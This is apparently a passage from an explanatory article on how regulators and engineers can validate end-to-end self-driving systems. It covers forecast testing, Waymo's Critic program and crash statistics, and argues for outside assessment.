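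Japan raised related concerns at the UN in October 2026. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary of its paper, Japan acknowledges that end-to-end systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but warns that accident investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Japan proposes identifying the issues first, then considering whether the rules need requirements specific to these systems.

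A separate forecast makes it easier to investigate a crash, because engineers can rerun the crash with the forecast replaced by what road users actually did. It can also help them find errors before a crash happens. A fleet may go millions of miles between serious crashes, but its forecasters produce probabilities for every nearby road user many times a second. Engineers can compare these with what people then did, and may find that turns given a 1 per cent probability happen 5 per cent of the time.

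The opposing view is that only driving behaviour should count, because a forecast harms nobody until the vehicle acts on it. Current regulation tends to follow this view. Siddartha Khastgir describes the UN rules as technology-neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The British government bases its draft principles on behaviour and covers explainability elsewhere in its rules.

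The planner may not use the forecast that engineers can read. Waymo wrote in 2025 that the parts of its model exchange learned numerical summaries, supplemented by explicit objects and road features. The model could output a sensible path for a cyclist but drive based on something else in those summaries. To show that the forecast affects the driving, engineers would have to change it and check that the vehicle drives differently.

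If a driving model doesn't output a forecast, engineers can run pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a cyclist shows signs of turning. A model that anticipates the turn should slow down when the signs appear, before the turn begins. If it slows down in both scenes, it may just be cautious near cyclists. Engineers can also train a small extra network to read a forecast from the model's internal values. This shows only that the information is present, and the driving may not depend on it.

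The final test has to be how the vehicle drives, whether or not its system produces separate forecasts, since a good forecast is no use if the planner ignores it. But if testers look only at driving behaviour, their evidence that the vehicle is safe in rare encounters has to come from rare outcomes or from simulation. A company that gives up separate forecasts loses another source of evidence about these encounters, where evidence is already scarce, so it should have to compensate with more scenario tests or a stronger independent fallback.

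The companies' designs may differ less than the argument suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds strong similarities in how Waymo, Tesla and Wayve describe their systems. Both sides also have commercial motives. Axios points out that the standards Waymo favours suit a company with years of testing, and that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the question. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University says the end-to-end approach lets companies cut staff and move faster, and gives those that struggled with modular systems another chance.

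### Who checks the checker

Waymo, which has published more about its practice than most companies, uses a program called the Critic to search driving logs for poor behaviour. Engineers use the results to train improved versions of the driving software, then test the changes in a simulator before release. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software could end up evaluating its own performance.

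Waymo derives the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so the Critic may have the same gaps as the forecasts and the simulated traffic. It may then fail to flag a vehicle that leaves no room for a rare movement by another road user. The onboard layer that checks paths also uses AI, so it needs its own validation, although fixed physical limits are easier to verify than a learned judgement.

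Results from the road do not depend on the simulator. The British consultation cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, covering 56.7 million driverless miles, that found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than for human drivers. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury, though Waymo supplied data for that study too. Serious injuries and injury claims are frequent enough to measure over these distances, but deaths are too rare. American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million.

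*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) disputes the claim that automated vehicles have already proved safer than people. The evidence on injuries is stronger than the article implies in the places where Waymo operates, but the doubt is justified for deaths, for other companies and for cities with unfamiliar traffic. A low overall injury rate also doesn't show that the forecasts are sound, because cautious planning and quick braking can make up for many faulty ones. An outside assessor could look for faulty forecasts using separate recordings and a simulator built by someone other than the vehicle's developer.
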